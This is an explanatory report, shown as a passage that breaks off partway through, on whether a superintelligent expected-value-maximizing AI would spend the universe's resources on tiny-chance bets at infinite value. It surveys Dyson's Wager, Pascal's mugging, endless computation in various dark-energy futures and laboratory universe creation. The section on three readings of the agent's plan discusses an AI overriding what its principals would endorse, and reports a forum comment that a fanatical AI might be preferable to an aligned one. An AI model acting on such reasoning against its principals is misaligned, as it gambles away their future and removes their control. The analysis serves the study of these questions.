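# Superintelligent agents that spend the universe's resources on long shots at infinite value

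## The problem and the terms needed to judge it

Some decision rules lead an agent to give up large, certain benefits for a tiny chance of something infinitely good. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly with human donors and gamblers in mind. It gets much bigger if the agent is a superintelligent AI that controls a large part of the universe and tries to maximize the expected total good in the world. Such an agent might devote almost all its resources to trying to compute forever, create new universes or escape a simulation, even though it expects each attempt to fail.

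The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates the problem with a case called Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One distributes bednets where malaria is endemic, and would certainly prevent one more death this year with the money. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, which the physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed. Positronium is a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run the minds of people living blissful lives, and keep doing so indefinitely. There is a tiny chance that the donation makes the difference between the research succeeding and failing, and so brings infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

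Many people's instinct is to buy the bednets. The most common theory of choice under risk implies that the donor should fund the research, however small the chance, as long as it is above zero. In Wilkinson's more extreme version, the chance is 1 in 10^100 and the bednets would save a billion lives, but the theory still implies that the donor should fund the research. Wilkinson finds this deeply counterintuitive, though the paper goes on to defend it.

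This report puts an AI system in the donor's place, as does *Fanaticism in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The system has many galaxies to spend instead of $2,000. Its equivalent of buying bednets is producing finite goods, meaning the good it could produce with known physics and limited resources, such as a very large number of people living well for a very long time. Its equivalent of funding positronium research is spending on an infinite-value hypothesis, meaning any hypothesis on which some available act would bring about infinite good. Its diversion is the share of its resources that it takes from finite goods and spends on such hypotheses. A donor who bets wrongly fails to save one life, and other donors can still buy bednets, but if an agent that controls most of the universe's resources bets wrongly, there may be no one else who can make up the loss.

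### What the agent is and what it adds up

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a similar definition from Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI. AI researchers often mean something stronger, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes as AI that can improve itself endlessly without human help. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), however, announced an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a federal document that uses the new term may be about an ordinary chatbot.

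The problem arises only if a superintelligent agent values things in a particular way. An aggregative agent values a world by adding up the value of its parts, such as lives or experiences. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) splits an ethical theory of this kind into four rules, which set what has value and how much, which region of the world to count, how to do the sum, and how to choose an act based on the sums. In the standard version, the agent counts the whole cosmos, uses ordinary addition, and picks an act with the highest expected value. Anyone who rejects the agent's conclusion has to reject at least one of these rules.

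An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives, so an agent that maximizes expected value prefers it to saving four people for certain. The same agent prefers a 1 in 10^100 chance of saving more than 10^100 people to saving one person for certain.

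A world can have infinite total value even if each life in it has only finite value. If there are endlessly many lives, and each is worth at least some fixed positive amount, the sum passes every finite number. (Without that minimum, the sum can stay finite, as with 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never gets past 1.) Bostrom points out that this is hard to dismiss for someone who holds an aggregative theory, on which a world is worth the sum of its parts. A person who hears Pascal's argument for betting on God, with eternal life as the prize, can answer that they do not want Heaven infinitely much. That answer is not available on an aggregative theory, because a world with endlessly many good lives has infinite value regardless of how strongly anyone feels about it.

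Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. An aggregative agent therefore ranks any chance of endless good lives above any finite good, but expected value alone gives it no way to choose which of these chances to spend resources on. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes the problem to a number system with only one positive infinity. In that system, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals 2 + 2 + 2 + …, and a half chance at an infinitely valuable gamble is worth as much as the gamble itself. Ord proposes a richer set of numbers in which the second sum is exactly twice the first. A cruder remedy is lexical priority, which always ranks one kind of good first and uses another only to break ties. Bostrom's "extended decision rule" treats infinite goods this way.

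Bostrom takes modern cosmology to suggest that the universe is probably already infinite, with infinitely many happy and unhappy people in it. If so, nothing anyone does can change the total value, and an aggregative agent has no reason to prefer ending a famine to causing one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. An agent that spends galaxies on long shots avoids this paralysis, perhaps because it takes the universe to be finite apart from what it might add, or because it counts only the difference its own acts make.

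### Two senses of fanaticism

Fanaticism, loosely, is the view that any sure good is worse than a chance, however tiny, of some sufficiently large good. In this literature the word is a technical term, though it may also be an insult, and it has two stricter meanings that are easy to confuse.

Bostrom's version of fanaticism concerns infinite goods. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, states it as the claim that any positive probability of any infinite good is better than any finite good for sure.

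Wilkinson's version uses only finite values. For any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a gamble that yields V with probability ε and nothing otherwise is better than v for certain. The prize has to grow as the odds get worse. Recent philosophical writing mostly uses this finite sense. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, for example, Tarsney (2026) asks whether one should give up any finite amount of value for a tiny probability of a gain if the gain is large enough. Nicholas Beckstead had earlier kept "fanaticism" for infinite goods and called something close to the finite version "recklessness". That distinction would have prevented some confusion, but it did not catch on.

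Wilkinson's fanaticism implies Bostrom's, but not the reverse. Suppose Wilkinson's version is true, so that some gamble on V lives beats the sure good. Replacing the V lives with endlessly many, at the same odds, can only improve the gamble, so the gamble on endless lives also beats the sure good. Anyone who refuses Dyson's Wager therefore has to reject both versions. But an agent could turn down every long shot at a finite prize, however big, and still put any chance of an infinite prize ahead of everything else. So making an agent refuse enormous finite gambles would not by itself stop it from taking infinite ones.

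Against a scheme to save a billion people, a critic can often just reply that the odds are too poor. Bostrom observes that this reply fails when the prize is infinite, since no positive probability is too small. The critic would have to show that the chance of success is smaller than every positive number, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

### The worked case

Suppose an agent controls every galaxy it could ever reach, about 4 billion according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay on humanity's share of the future. With known physics it can surely support 10^40 good lives. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses an estimate of 10^16 people who could still live on Earth while it stays habitable, which is smaller by a factor of 10^24.

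The agent can divert a share x of its resources, from 0 to 1, to an infinite-value hypothesis. It then supports 10^40·(1−x) good lives for certain and has a chance p(x) = 10^-12·√x of producing endless good lives. If the scheme fails, the diverted share produces nothing.

| Share diverted (x) | Galaxies diverted | Good lives lost for certain | Chance of endless good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
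| One millionth | 4,000 | 10^34 | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1% | 40 million | 10^38 | 1 in 10^13 |
| 25% | 1 billion | 2.5 × 10^39 | 1 in 2 × 10^12 |
| 100% | 4 billion | 10^40 | 1 in 10^12 |

The one in a trillion and the square root are illustrative, not derived from physics, and a real agent's estimates could differ from them by many orders of magnitude. The general pattern matters more than the exact values. Even an agent that diverts everything has only a one in a trillion chance of success, so anyone who approves the plan should expect to end up with an empty universe. The square root gives diminishing returns, with the first 1% of the galaxies providing a tenth of the total available probability and the last 1% about half a percent of it. But the curve never goes flat, so each additional galaxy, up to the last, raises the probability a little. If the curve levelled off at some point, the agent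 could spend the remaining galaxies on people without reducing its chance of success.

The case also simplifies by assuming that all the lives are equally good, that the scheme carries no risk of infinite harm, and that the world contains no other infinite value. The agent's probabilities are its honest best estimates given its evidence.

If success produces a finite number N of good lives instead of infinitely many, the case becomes one of Wilkinson's. Diverting everything then has an expected value of 10^-12 × N lives, which exceeds the certain 10^40 when N is more than 10^52. Someone who doubts that infinite value is possible therefore still has to say whether the agent should divert everything for a 10^-12 chance of 10^60 lives.

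### Why this is not Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is probably the best-known puzzle about tiny probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the stranger makes a promise instead. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the stranger is able and willing to deliver whatever is promised. The stranger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

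The mugger chooses a prize large enough to swamp Pascal's doubts, which gives Pascal several decent replies. He can say that strangers who make such offers nearly always lie, that bigger promises deserve less belief (Pascal does say this about an early offer of 20,000 livres), or that a policy of paying would invite more muggers. None of these replies helps against the agent in the worked case, because nobody is threatening it or promising it anything. It has found a physical hypothesis that allows endless computation, assigned it a probability, and worked out what resources the attempt would take. The size of the prize follows from the hypothesis, and refusing to pursue it would not deter anyone.

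Balfour's dialogue falls somewhere in between. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal a story about a plague and a brewery that makes vaccines. The story persuades the victim that buying the mugger a pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future people, an expected gain of ten lives. It is very probably a con, though the figures for the future population are serious. The mugger then stops and explains that the victim will go on being mugged for life "by the future of humanity itself", because every trip to the shops slightly changes the odds of human extinction. By then no one is deceiving the victim, whose choices are driven by reasoning alone, as the agent's are.

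A long shot can still be a bad bet when no one is cheating. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers for a person's pocket change. In one, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord promises that if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the first and accept the second. The reason given is that snow in Los Angeles is merely unlikely, while the magic could work only if the world were of a kind that one scarcely believes in. An agent's scheme for endless lives could resemble either offer, depending on how seriously the agent takes the cosmology that the scheme needs.

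Long shots are hard to judge even when the source is trustworthy. Kowalczyk supposes that a reliable expert, "not an eloquent mugger", reports a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. With even a minute margin of error in that probability, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so one can reasonably hesitate to choose the long shot over saving one person for sure. This is a good reason for caution about long shots at finite value, but a much weaker one for long shots at infinite value, because their expected value stays infinite unless the margin of error includes a probability of zero.

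### Three readings of the agent's plan

Someone who has to approve or block the plan could see it as misalignment, meaning that an AI system is pursuing ends, or using means, that the people it acts for would not endorse. Those people wanted a flourishing future, and the agent is about to give it up for a gamble that will almost certainly leave them with nothing. This judgment depends on what the people would endorse, so it can hold even if the agent's arithmetic contains no errors.

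Or the agent may have correct values. It cares about good lives, counts all of them, and does not treat a small chance as no chance. In that case, the people who object are mistaken, and an AI built to share their reluctance would do worse by its own standards and by the right ones. A comment under *Why I'm a fanatic*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that a fanatic might therefore prefer a fanatical AI to an aligned one.

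The remaining possibility is that the agent is right to want good lives, but its rule for turning values and probabilities into choices fails when those values or probabilities are extreme. Two common repairs are a bounded utility function, which is a measure of preference that rises with the amount of good but never passes a fixed ceiling, and probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. Yudkowsky worried that an AI could have this kind of fault. A person offered the mugger's deal keeps the five dollars even without being able to say which step of the argument is wrong, but a machine that only follows the calculation has no other basis for refusing.

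More than one of these can be true at once. People might refuse to endorse a plan that is in fact the best one, in which case the agent has correct values but is still misaligned with them. The agent's consistency doesn't settle the matter either, because decision theory takes preferences as given, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* notes. An agent could consistently prefer either 10^40 lives or a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless ones.

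## Endless computation in this universe

The most direct way to produce infinite value is to keep minds running forever. Every thought uses energy, but in 1979 Freeman Dyson, the physicist behind Dyson's Wager, noticed that a finite supply might still be enough. A colder computer uses less energy per thought, and if that amount falls fast enough, an endless series of thoughts uses a finite total. Whether an agent could exploit this depends on how cold a computer can get in the far future. Cosmologists have changed their answer to that question once since 1979 and may be changing it again.

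### Dyson's scheme

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its material, so a faithful copy in another substance would also be conscious. If minds need flesh and blood, they also need warmth and liquid water, which can't be maintained forever because a galaxy's fuel eventually runs out. He also assumed that a copy adapted to a lower temperature has the same experiences, only proportionally slower, and called this the biological scaling hypothesis. At half the temperature, a thought that took one second takes two. The equations of quantum mechanics make this plausible, but Dyson admitted that no experiment could test it.

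On these assumptions, the number of thoughts per second is proportional to the temperature T. The energy each thought uses is also proportional to T, because shedding a given amount of entropy (roughly, disorder) takes less energy at a lower temperature. Power, the product of the two, is therefore proportional to T². Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought but cuts the power to a quarter.

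If T falls over time as t^-α, the total number of thoughts is the integral of t^-α over all future time, which is infinite if α is at most 1. The total energy is the integral of t^-2α, which is finite if α is above 1/2. Any α above 1/2 and at most 1 therefore allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy. Freese and Kinney call this requirement Dyson's condition in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. With α = 3/4, for example, the energy needed for the nth thought falls as 1/n³, and the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + ... never exceeds 1.21. The thoughts come very slowly, since reaching twice as many takes 16 times as long.

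A computer also has to get rid of its heat, and this nearly makes the scheme fail. Heat output falls as T², but the maximum power that a radiator with a given number of electrons can send into space falls as T³. Below a temperature of about 10^-12 kelvin multiplied by Q/N, the computer makes heat faster than it can lose it. Here Q is the entropy the mind produces per thought (about 10^23 bits for a human) and N is the number of electrons in the radiator. N cannot grow forever on a finite supply of matter, and Q cannot shrink forever without the mind ceasing to be a mind. The computer therefore cannot cool below some minimum working temperature, where it uses power at a constant rate until its energy runs out.

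Dyson's solution was hibernation. The computer thinks only part of the time but radiates all the time, so heat that builds up while it is awake can escape while it hibernates. If the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall with time as t^-p, the number of thoughts is proportional to the integral of t^-2p and the energy use to the integral of t^-3p. If p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2, the number of thoughts is infinite but the energy use is finite. Dyson used p = 3/8. On that schedule, when the universe is 100 million times its present age, a society runs at a thousandth of its starting temperature and is awake a thousandth of the time. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live like this forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

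### Krauss and Starkman's objections

When Dyson was writing, physicists assumed that the expansion of the universe was slowing down, but in the late 1990s astronomers found that it is speeding up. The simplest explanation was a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concluded that Dyson's scheme fails in such a universe, and probably in any other.

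With a cosmological constant, a horizon about 18 billion light-years away surrounds every observer, and no signal from beyond it will ever arrive. The horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a fixed temperature of roughly 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. A computer could run colder than this only with a refrigerator, which would use more energy than the cooling saved. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite stock of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

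Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilization can collect infinite energy in any expanding universe, by any method. With a cosmological constant, most of the energy also recedes out of reach. Every 150 billion years, light from outside our local supercluster of galaxies stretches by another factor of about 5,000. An agent that wants distant galaxies has to reach them early. The energy that remains within reach would still sustain beings with metabolisms like ours for more than 10^50 years.

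Hibernation also has a problem that does not depend on the cosmological constant. A sleeping computer needs an alarm clock. The clock uses some power, and a random fluctuation will eventually break it. More matter can make failures rarer, but a clock built from finitely many particles still has a finite expected life. If it fails while everyone is asleep, nobody can fix it. For an agent that maximizes expected value, some chance that the clock never fails would be enough, and the clock would have that chance if breakdowns became rare quickly enough. Cooling suppresses failures caused by heat, but it does not stop quantum tunnelling, in which particles slip through a barrier that they lack the energy to climb over. Tunnelling continues even at absolute zero.

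Krauss and Starkman's most general argument against endless computation is based on the computer's energy levels. A computation that sheds heat leaves the machine in a lower energy state, so infinitely many of them would require infinitely many lower states, which no finite system has. A machine can in principle compute without shedding heat if it works slowly enough and never erases anything, but a finite memory fills up, and erasing it takes energy. Without erasure, the machine can only shuffle the same data back and forth, which Krauss and Starkman do not consider life.

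### Dyson's analogue reply

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, reported that after two years of arguing by email, both sides seemed to be right. Krauss and Starkman are right about digital life, which stores information in discrete states separated by a fixed energy gap. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the machine freezes and can no longer process anything. Analogue life, which uses continuous quantities, might avoid this. Dyson's example comes from Fred Hoyle's science fiction novel *The Black Cloud*, which features a thinking cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. As such a cloud cools, it spreads out, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. The cloud therefore doesn't run out of states, and its memory can keep growing.

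This is a good answer to the argument about energy levels, though a dust cloud is far from a worked-out design. It doesn't help if there is a cosmological constant, since a cloud cannot cool below the temperature of the cosmological horizon either, and the essay does not address the alarm clock problem. Krauss and Starkman had not conceded when Dyson wrote the essay. Even on Dyson's view, an agent's plan to run minds forever on digital hardware fails.

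### Other kinds of accelerating universe

Dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion, and a cosmological constant is only one candidate for it. Cosmologists describe the candidates with a number w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If w is −1, the density stays constant, as with a cosmological constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out as space expands but still speeds up the expansion. If w is below −1, dark energy gets denser as space expands.

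Freese and Kinney found that the minimum temperature occurs only when w = −1. For any constant w above −1, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/t. A hibernating computer never needs to cool faster than t^-1/2, so it always has a colder background to radiate into, and Dyson's condition holds. They also studied quintessence, a hypothetical field whose energy slowly declines as its value φ changes. If the energy is proportional to φ^n, Dyson's condition holds when n is below −2. When n is between −2 and 0, the horizon cools too slowly.

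Freese and Kinney also answer the argument about energy levels. As the horizon grows, lower and lower energy states become available without end. They call this speculative, and they doubt whether a system with this property counts as finite. They concede that its memory would be finite, because accelerating expansion carries any new building material out of reach. The system could compute forever but would eventually have to repeat itself. Whether this amounts to infinite value therefore depends on whether the agent counts a repeated experience as a new one, and the rule of simply adding up good experiences does not settle that.

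By this result, whether endless computation is feasible depends on the exact value of w. The scheme fails if w is −1, but it passes the temperature test after a very long wait if w stays at −0.999 forever. Any measurement with a margin of error would leave room for values slightly above −1, so even data that agreed perfectly with a cosmological constant would not reduce the chance of endless computation to zero.

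### What the DESI survey has found

However, three years of observations in the second data release from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) favored a model in which w changes over time rather than a cosmological constant. DESI, on a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, and cosmologists use this spacing as a ruler to work out how fast space expanded at different times.

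The strength of the evidence depends on which data are combined with DESI's map. *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (Chaudhary, Capozziello and colleagues, 2025) lists a 3.1σ preference for changing dark energy when the map is combined with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch that large about once in 500 tries. Adding one of three catalogs of exploding stars gives 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the catalog. The highest figure came from the Dark Energy Survey's catalog, and it dropped to 3.2σ when that survey's team recalibrated its data. Physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery.

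Other analyses disagree about how much evidence is left that dark energy changes over time. Chaudhary and colleagues find only 1.1σ to 2.3σ, and trace much of the signal in DESI's data to two samples of bright red galaxies. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) finds 2.1σ to 3.7σ, using five different formulas for how w might change. The usual picture is that w was below −1 in the past and is above it now, so dark energy is currently weakening.

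More evidence arrived in 2026, and most of it pointed the same way. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a catalog of almost 3,000 exploding stars also favors changing dark energy. The final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory, according to *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the expansion may differ from what theory predicts. In 2025 a team at Yonsei University made the more radical suggestion that the expansion isn't accelerating at all, but *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) calls this a false alarm.

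Better data may settle whether dark energy has changed. *Constraining Dynamical Dark Energy with Tomographic Galaxy and CMB Weak Lensing* (2026) estimates that future surveys could raise the present evidence for a change from 3.0σ to about 5.2σ if the best-fit values stay where they are, which is optimistic. But Dyson's scheme depends on what dark energy will do forever, and these surveys measure only what it did over the past several billion years.

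### Which futures would let the scheme work

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo 2026) describes three possible futures for the universe in light of the DESI results. Dark energy may regain its strength, and the accelerating expansion would then continue forever. It may fade to almost nothing but stay positive, so that matter dominates again and the expansion continues ever more slowly. Or its density may become negative, and the universe would then stop expanding and collapse in a Big Crunch. In one simple model of the collapse, the universe lasts about 35 billion years in total, with about 21 billion of them still to come.

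In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted a model in which dark energy comes from a field similar to the Higgs field. They got a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually collapse and a 6.2% probability that it will expand forever. These numbers hold only if their model is right. In the best-fitting version of the model, the universe does not collapse, and they used the exploding-star data from before the recalibration. Schilling's article describes a Big Crunch as a remote possibility, which seems closer to the evidence.

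Neither outcome in their model supports Dyson's scheme for endless computation, though. In the 6.2% of cases without a collapse, the field settles at a positive energy and then acts as a cosmological constant, with a fixed minimum temperature. In a collapse, the universe heats up as it shrinks, and Dyson considered whether minds could speed up enough to fit endless thoughts into a finite time. He found that they could not.

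| Future of dark energy | Temperature of the background | Prospects for Dyson's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or settles at a positive constant | Falls to a fixed minimum | Fails |
| Thins out forever, with constant w above −1 | Horizon cools as 1/t | Passes the temperature test |
| Thins out too slowly (n between −2 and 0) | Horizon cools as t^-1/3 or slower | Fails |
| Fades until matter dominates again | Microwave background cools as t^-2/3 | Passes the temperature test |
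| Turns negative and the universe collapses | Rises | Fails |

Passing the temperature test isn't enough. The alarm clock must also last, and either Dyson's analogue reply or Freese and Kinney's growing-horizon argument must be correct about energy levels. The return of matter adds another danger. Krauss and Starkman note that in a flat universe dominated by matter, ever larger structures may keep forming and collapsing, and a civilization might end up inside an enormous black hole. If it instead ends up on an isolated island of matter, its energy is finite, but that is enough for Dyson's scheme.

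### A ceiling on value

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that if current physics is roughly right, no decision can produce infinite value. They reason that accelerating expansion puts everything more than about 14.5 billion light-years away permanently out of reach, so the supply of matter is finite. Usable time is also finite, because protons probably decay, black holes evaporate, and eventually nothing remains that could compute or live.

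Physics also limits how much information a finite region can hold. The Bekenstein bound, which depends on a sphere's size and energy, allows at most 2.5 × 10^106 bits in the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10^121 bits in the reachable universe. Another bound limits computation to about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy in a quantum bit. Sandberg and Manheim assume that minds obey physics, and that values depend either on the physical world or on what physical brains can conceive of. On these assumptions, only finitely many steps from worse to better can separate the finitely many possible states of the world.

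Economic growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by 10^860. Humanity could settle at most the Milky Way in that time. Even if humanity turned the galaxy's entire mass into 4 × 10^40 people (ignoring their need for air, food and gravity), each producing $1 million a year, everything humanity could invest today would return about 0.08% a year over that period.

In a finite universe, someone can always give one good lexical priority over another without assigning it infinite value. Suppose somebody would not give up one banana for any number of blueberries. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 3 × 10^45 blueberries. If this person values a banana slightly more than that many blueberries, they make exactly the same choices as if it were infinitely valuable.

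This ceiling rules out infinite prizes but still allows enormous ones. In the worked case, diverting everything wins once the prize exceeds 10^52 good lives, and the storage bound leaves room for that many, with about 10^70 bits for each. An agent that accepted every step of Sandberg and Manheim's argument could still spend all its galaxies on a long shot at a finite prize.

The argument about time is also out of date. The 2021 paper said there was no evidence for or against a changing w, which is no longer true. It also cites Krauss and Starkman to claim that accelerating expansion makes hibernation hopeless, but Freese and Kinney had already shown that this holds for only some kinds of acceleration. The argument about space holds up better, because the horizon remains as long as w stays below −1/3. Proton decay would still destroy any computer built of ordinary atoms. Positronium, the material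 in Dyson's Wager, contains no protons, only electrons and their antiparticles.

### If the physics is wrong

A limit based on current physics is only as certain as that physics, and many successful theories have turned out to be false. Sandberg and Manheim accept that they cannot refute this objection, and they allow a very small but non-zero probability that the laws of physics permit infinities. They keep the probability small because new theories mostly refine old ones instead of overturning them, as Einstein's refined Newton's, and have tended to add limits. Relativity, for example, permits fewer kinds of motion than classical mechanics.

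Those are good reasons for a low probability, but not for zero, and Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance of being wrong makes the expected value infinite. They do propose a floor for probabilities. If Robert thinks he has a 10^-100 chance of receiving $100 billion, then bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows would not convince him that it had happened. Sandberg and Manheim argue that if no possible evidence could convince someone of an outcome, its probability should play no part in decisions. They set the floor at about 1 in e^(10^123), based on the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe. The worked case's probability of one in a trillion is far above that floor.

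A one-in-a-trillion chance that this universe permits endless computation seems low. Dark energy would have to keep thinning forever, some form of matter would have to last, and Krauss and Starkman would have to be wrong about clocks and energy levels. Each condition is doubtful, but none of these papers gives a reason to put the combined odds anywhere near that low.

However, the agent's plan depends on the chance that its spending makes the difference, which could be far smaller than the chance that endless computation is possible. If the universe does not permit endless computation, no number of galaxies will help. If it does, Dyson's estimate of eight hours of sunlight suggests that the first galaxy would supply more than enough fuel. Further galaxies could supply resources for research and for spare parts to keep the clocks running, which might help. But the worked case assumes that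 even the last of 4 billion galaxies improves the odds, and the agent would have to show why that is true of this scheme.

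## Making new universes

An agent that cannot keep minds running forever in this universe could try to make another one. Sandberg and Manheim's ceiling on value depends on the finite amount of matter within reach, and a new universe would have its own space and matter. Physicists have studied how to make one in a laboratory since the 1980s, and the ingredients weigh only about 10 kilograms. Making them grow into a universe is much harder, and if it worked, the maker would lose contact with the new universe almost immediately.

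### How 10 kilograms could become a universe

The idea of making new universes comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. In a common version, space began as a false vacuum, a state that looks empty but stores a great deal of energy and releases it only slowly. It is like a ball resting in a hollow high on a hillside, which would roll down if something got it over the rim.

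Ordinary gas thins out as it expands, but a false vacuum keeps the same density, about 10^73 grams per cubic centimeter in an example from *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (Aguirre 2007). Extra volume therefore takes extra energy, so a false vacuum pulls back when stretched, which physicists call negative pressure. In general relativity, pressure affects gravity too, and a pressure this negative makes gravity repel. The region grows by a factor of at least 10^25 in about 10^-32 seconds. Then the false vacuum decays into hot particles, and a Big Bang like ours follows. Energy is still conserved, because the expanding region's negative gravitational energy offsets the energy of the new matter.

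In *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, Alan Guth estimates that making a universe without inflation would take about 10^32 times the mass of the Sun, while with inflation a speck of false vacuum about 10^-24 centimeters across, with a mass of about 10 kilograms, would be enough. Guth assumes an energy of 10^14 GeV, typical of grand unified theories, in which three of the forces of nature merge at high energies. In *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, Andrei Linde puts the mass at about 100 kilograms for a similar model, and at a few hundred-thousandths of a gram if inflation starts at the highest possible energy.

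The speck should inflate when seen from inside but shrink when seen from outside, where its pressure is lower than that of its surroundings. Both can happen because the speck expands by making new space behind a narrow throat, without pushing into the old space. An outside observer sees only a black hole. The throat then pinches shut, leaving a separate "child" universe. The laboratory would survive, and Linde calculates that the black hole would evaporate in a tiny fraction of a second.

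### The singularity obstacle

A small bubble of false vacuum grows to a maximum size and then collapses. Without quantum effects, a bubble can become a universe only if its mass is above a critical value, about 10 kilograms in Guth's example. Edward Farhi and Guth showed in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) that any spherical bubble that grows past a critical size must have come from a singularity, a place where general relativity breaks down.

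Their proof applies a theorem by Roger Penrose with time reversed. Penrose showed that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity. In reverse, a region that expands as fast as an inflating bubble must have started from one. The Big Bang may have been such a singularity, but none seems to be available today. The singularity in an ordinary black hole would not work because it lies in the future of whatever falls in, and the bubble needs one in its past.

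The proof has two gaps. It assumes that no light ray meets negative energy, which holds for nearly all matter in classical physics but can fail for quantum fields. For non-spherical bubbles, Farhi and Guth found only a condition that a bubble would have to meet, and they did not know whether any could.

### Tunnelling past the obstacle

Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven asked in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990) whether quantum tunnelling could turn a small bubble into a universe. Making a bubble below the critical mass does not require a singularity. Such a bubble would normally expand, stop and collapse, but there is a tiny chance that it would tunnel into a larger bubble of the same mass, which would keep expanding and become a universe.

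In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues give the probability of making a new universe as roughly e^(-1/H²), where H is the new universe's expansion rate in Planck units. At grand-unification energies, H is about 10^-7, so the probability is about e^(-10^14), or 1 in 10^(43 trillion). Guth says that in a laboratory such a probability "must be considered equivalent to zero". The probability rises steeply with energy and might become reasonably high near the Planck scale, where quantum effects on gravity become strong and physicists have no established theory.

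An agent that maximizes expected value would not round the probability of making a new universe to zero. Even Sandberg and Manheim's proposed floor of 1 in e^(10^123) is too low to exclude it.

The calculation itself may be wrong. Physicists usually calculate a tunnelling probability by finding a smooth four-dimensional shape that connects the starting state to the final one. Farhi, Guth and Guven found that no such shape exists here, so they used an object they called a "pseudomanifold", parts of which count as negative volume, and conjectured that it gives the right answer. But Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski then got the same answer by a different method, without running into inconsistencies. Guth also finds it hard to believe that tunnelling is forbidden, since no conservation law seems to rule it out.

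The agreement is reassuring, but both teams made the same assumptions, and Linde questions two of them. They treated the bubble's wall as very thin, but Linde knows of no standard version of the newer inflation models with such a thin wall. They also started with a small bubble in otherwise empty space. The only known way to make one is to heat a region until it enters the false vacuum. In realistic models, the hot particles would then hold far more energy than the false vacuum, so the bubble would behave quite differently from the one the teams studied.

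Aguirre points out that, strangely, a universe still forms in the calculation as the mass of the starting bubble shrinks to zero, as if the original space had nothing to do with it. In another calculation, a region larger than the cosmic horizon jumps into a false vacuum. Someone could in principle enter the resulting universe, but the jump is vastly less likely than even the process Farhi, Guth and Guven describe. The two processes connect the same starting and final states by different paths, and Aguirre thinks it may take a theory of quantum gravity to determine which one occurs.

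### Linde's estimate

Linde instead started from the fact that fields fluctuate at random everywhere. Occasionally the fluctuations add up to a field strong enough, over a large enough region, to start inflation. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the probability of this is about e^(-φ²/2s²), where φ is the field strength needed and s is the typical size of a fluctuation. Linde tested this method on tunnelling problems that physicists had already solved, and it gave the right exponents to within a factor of about two.

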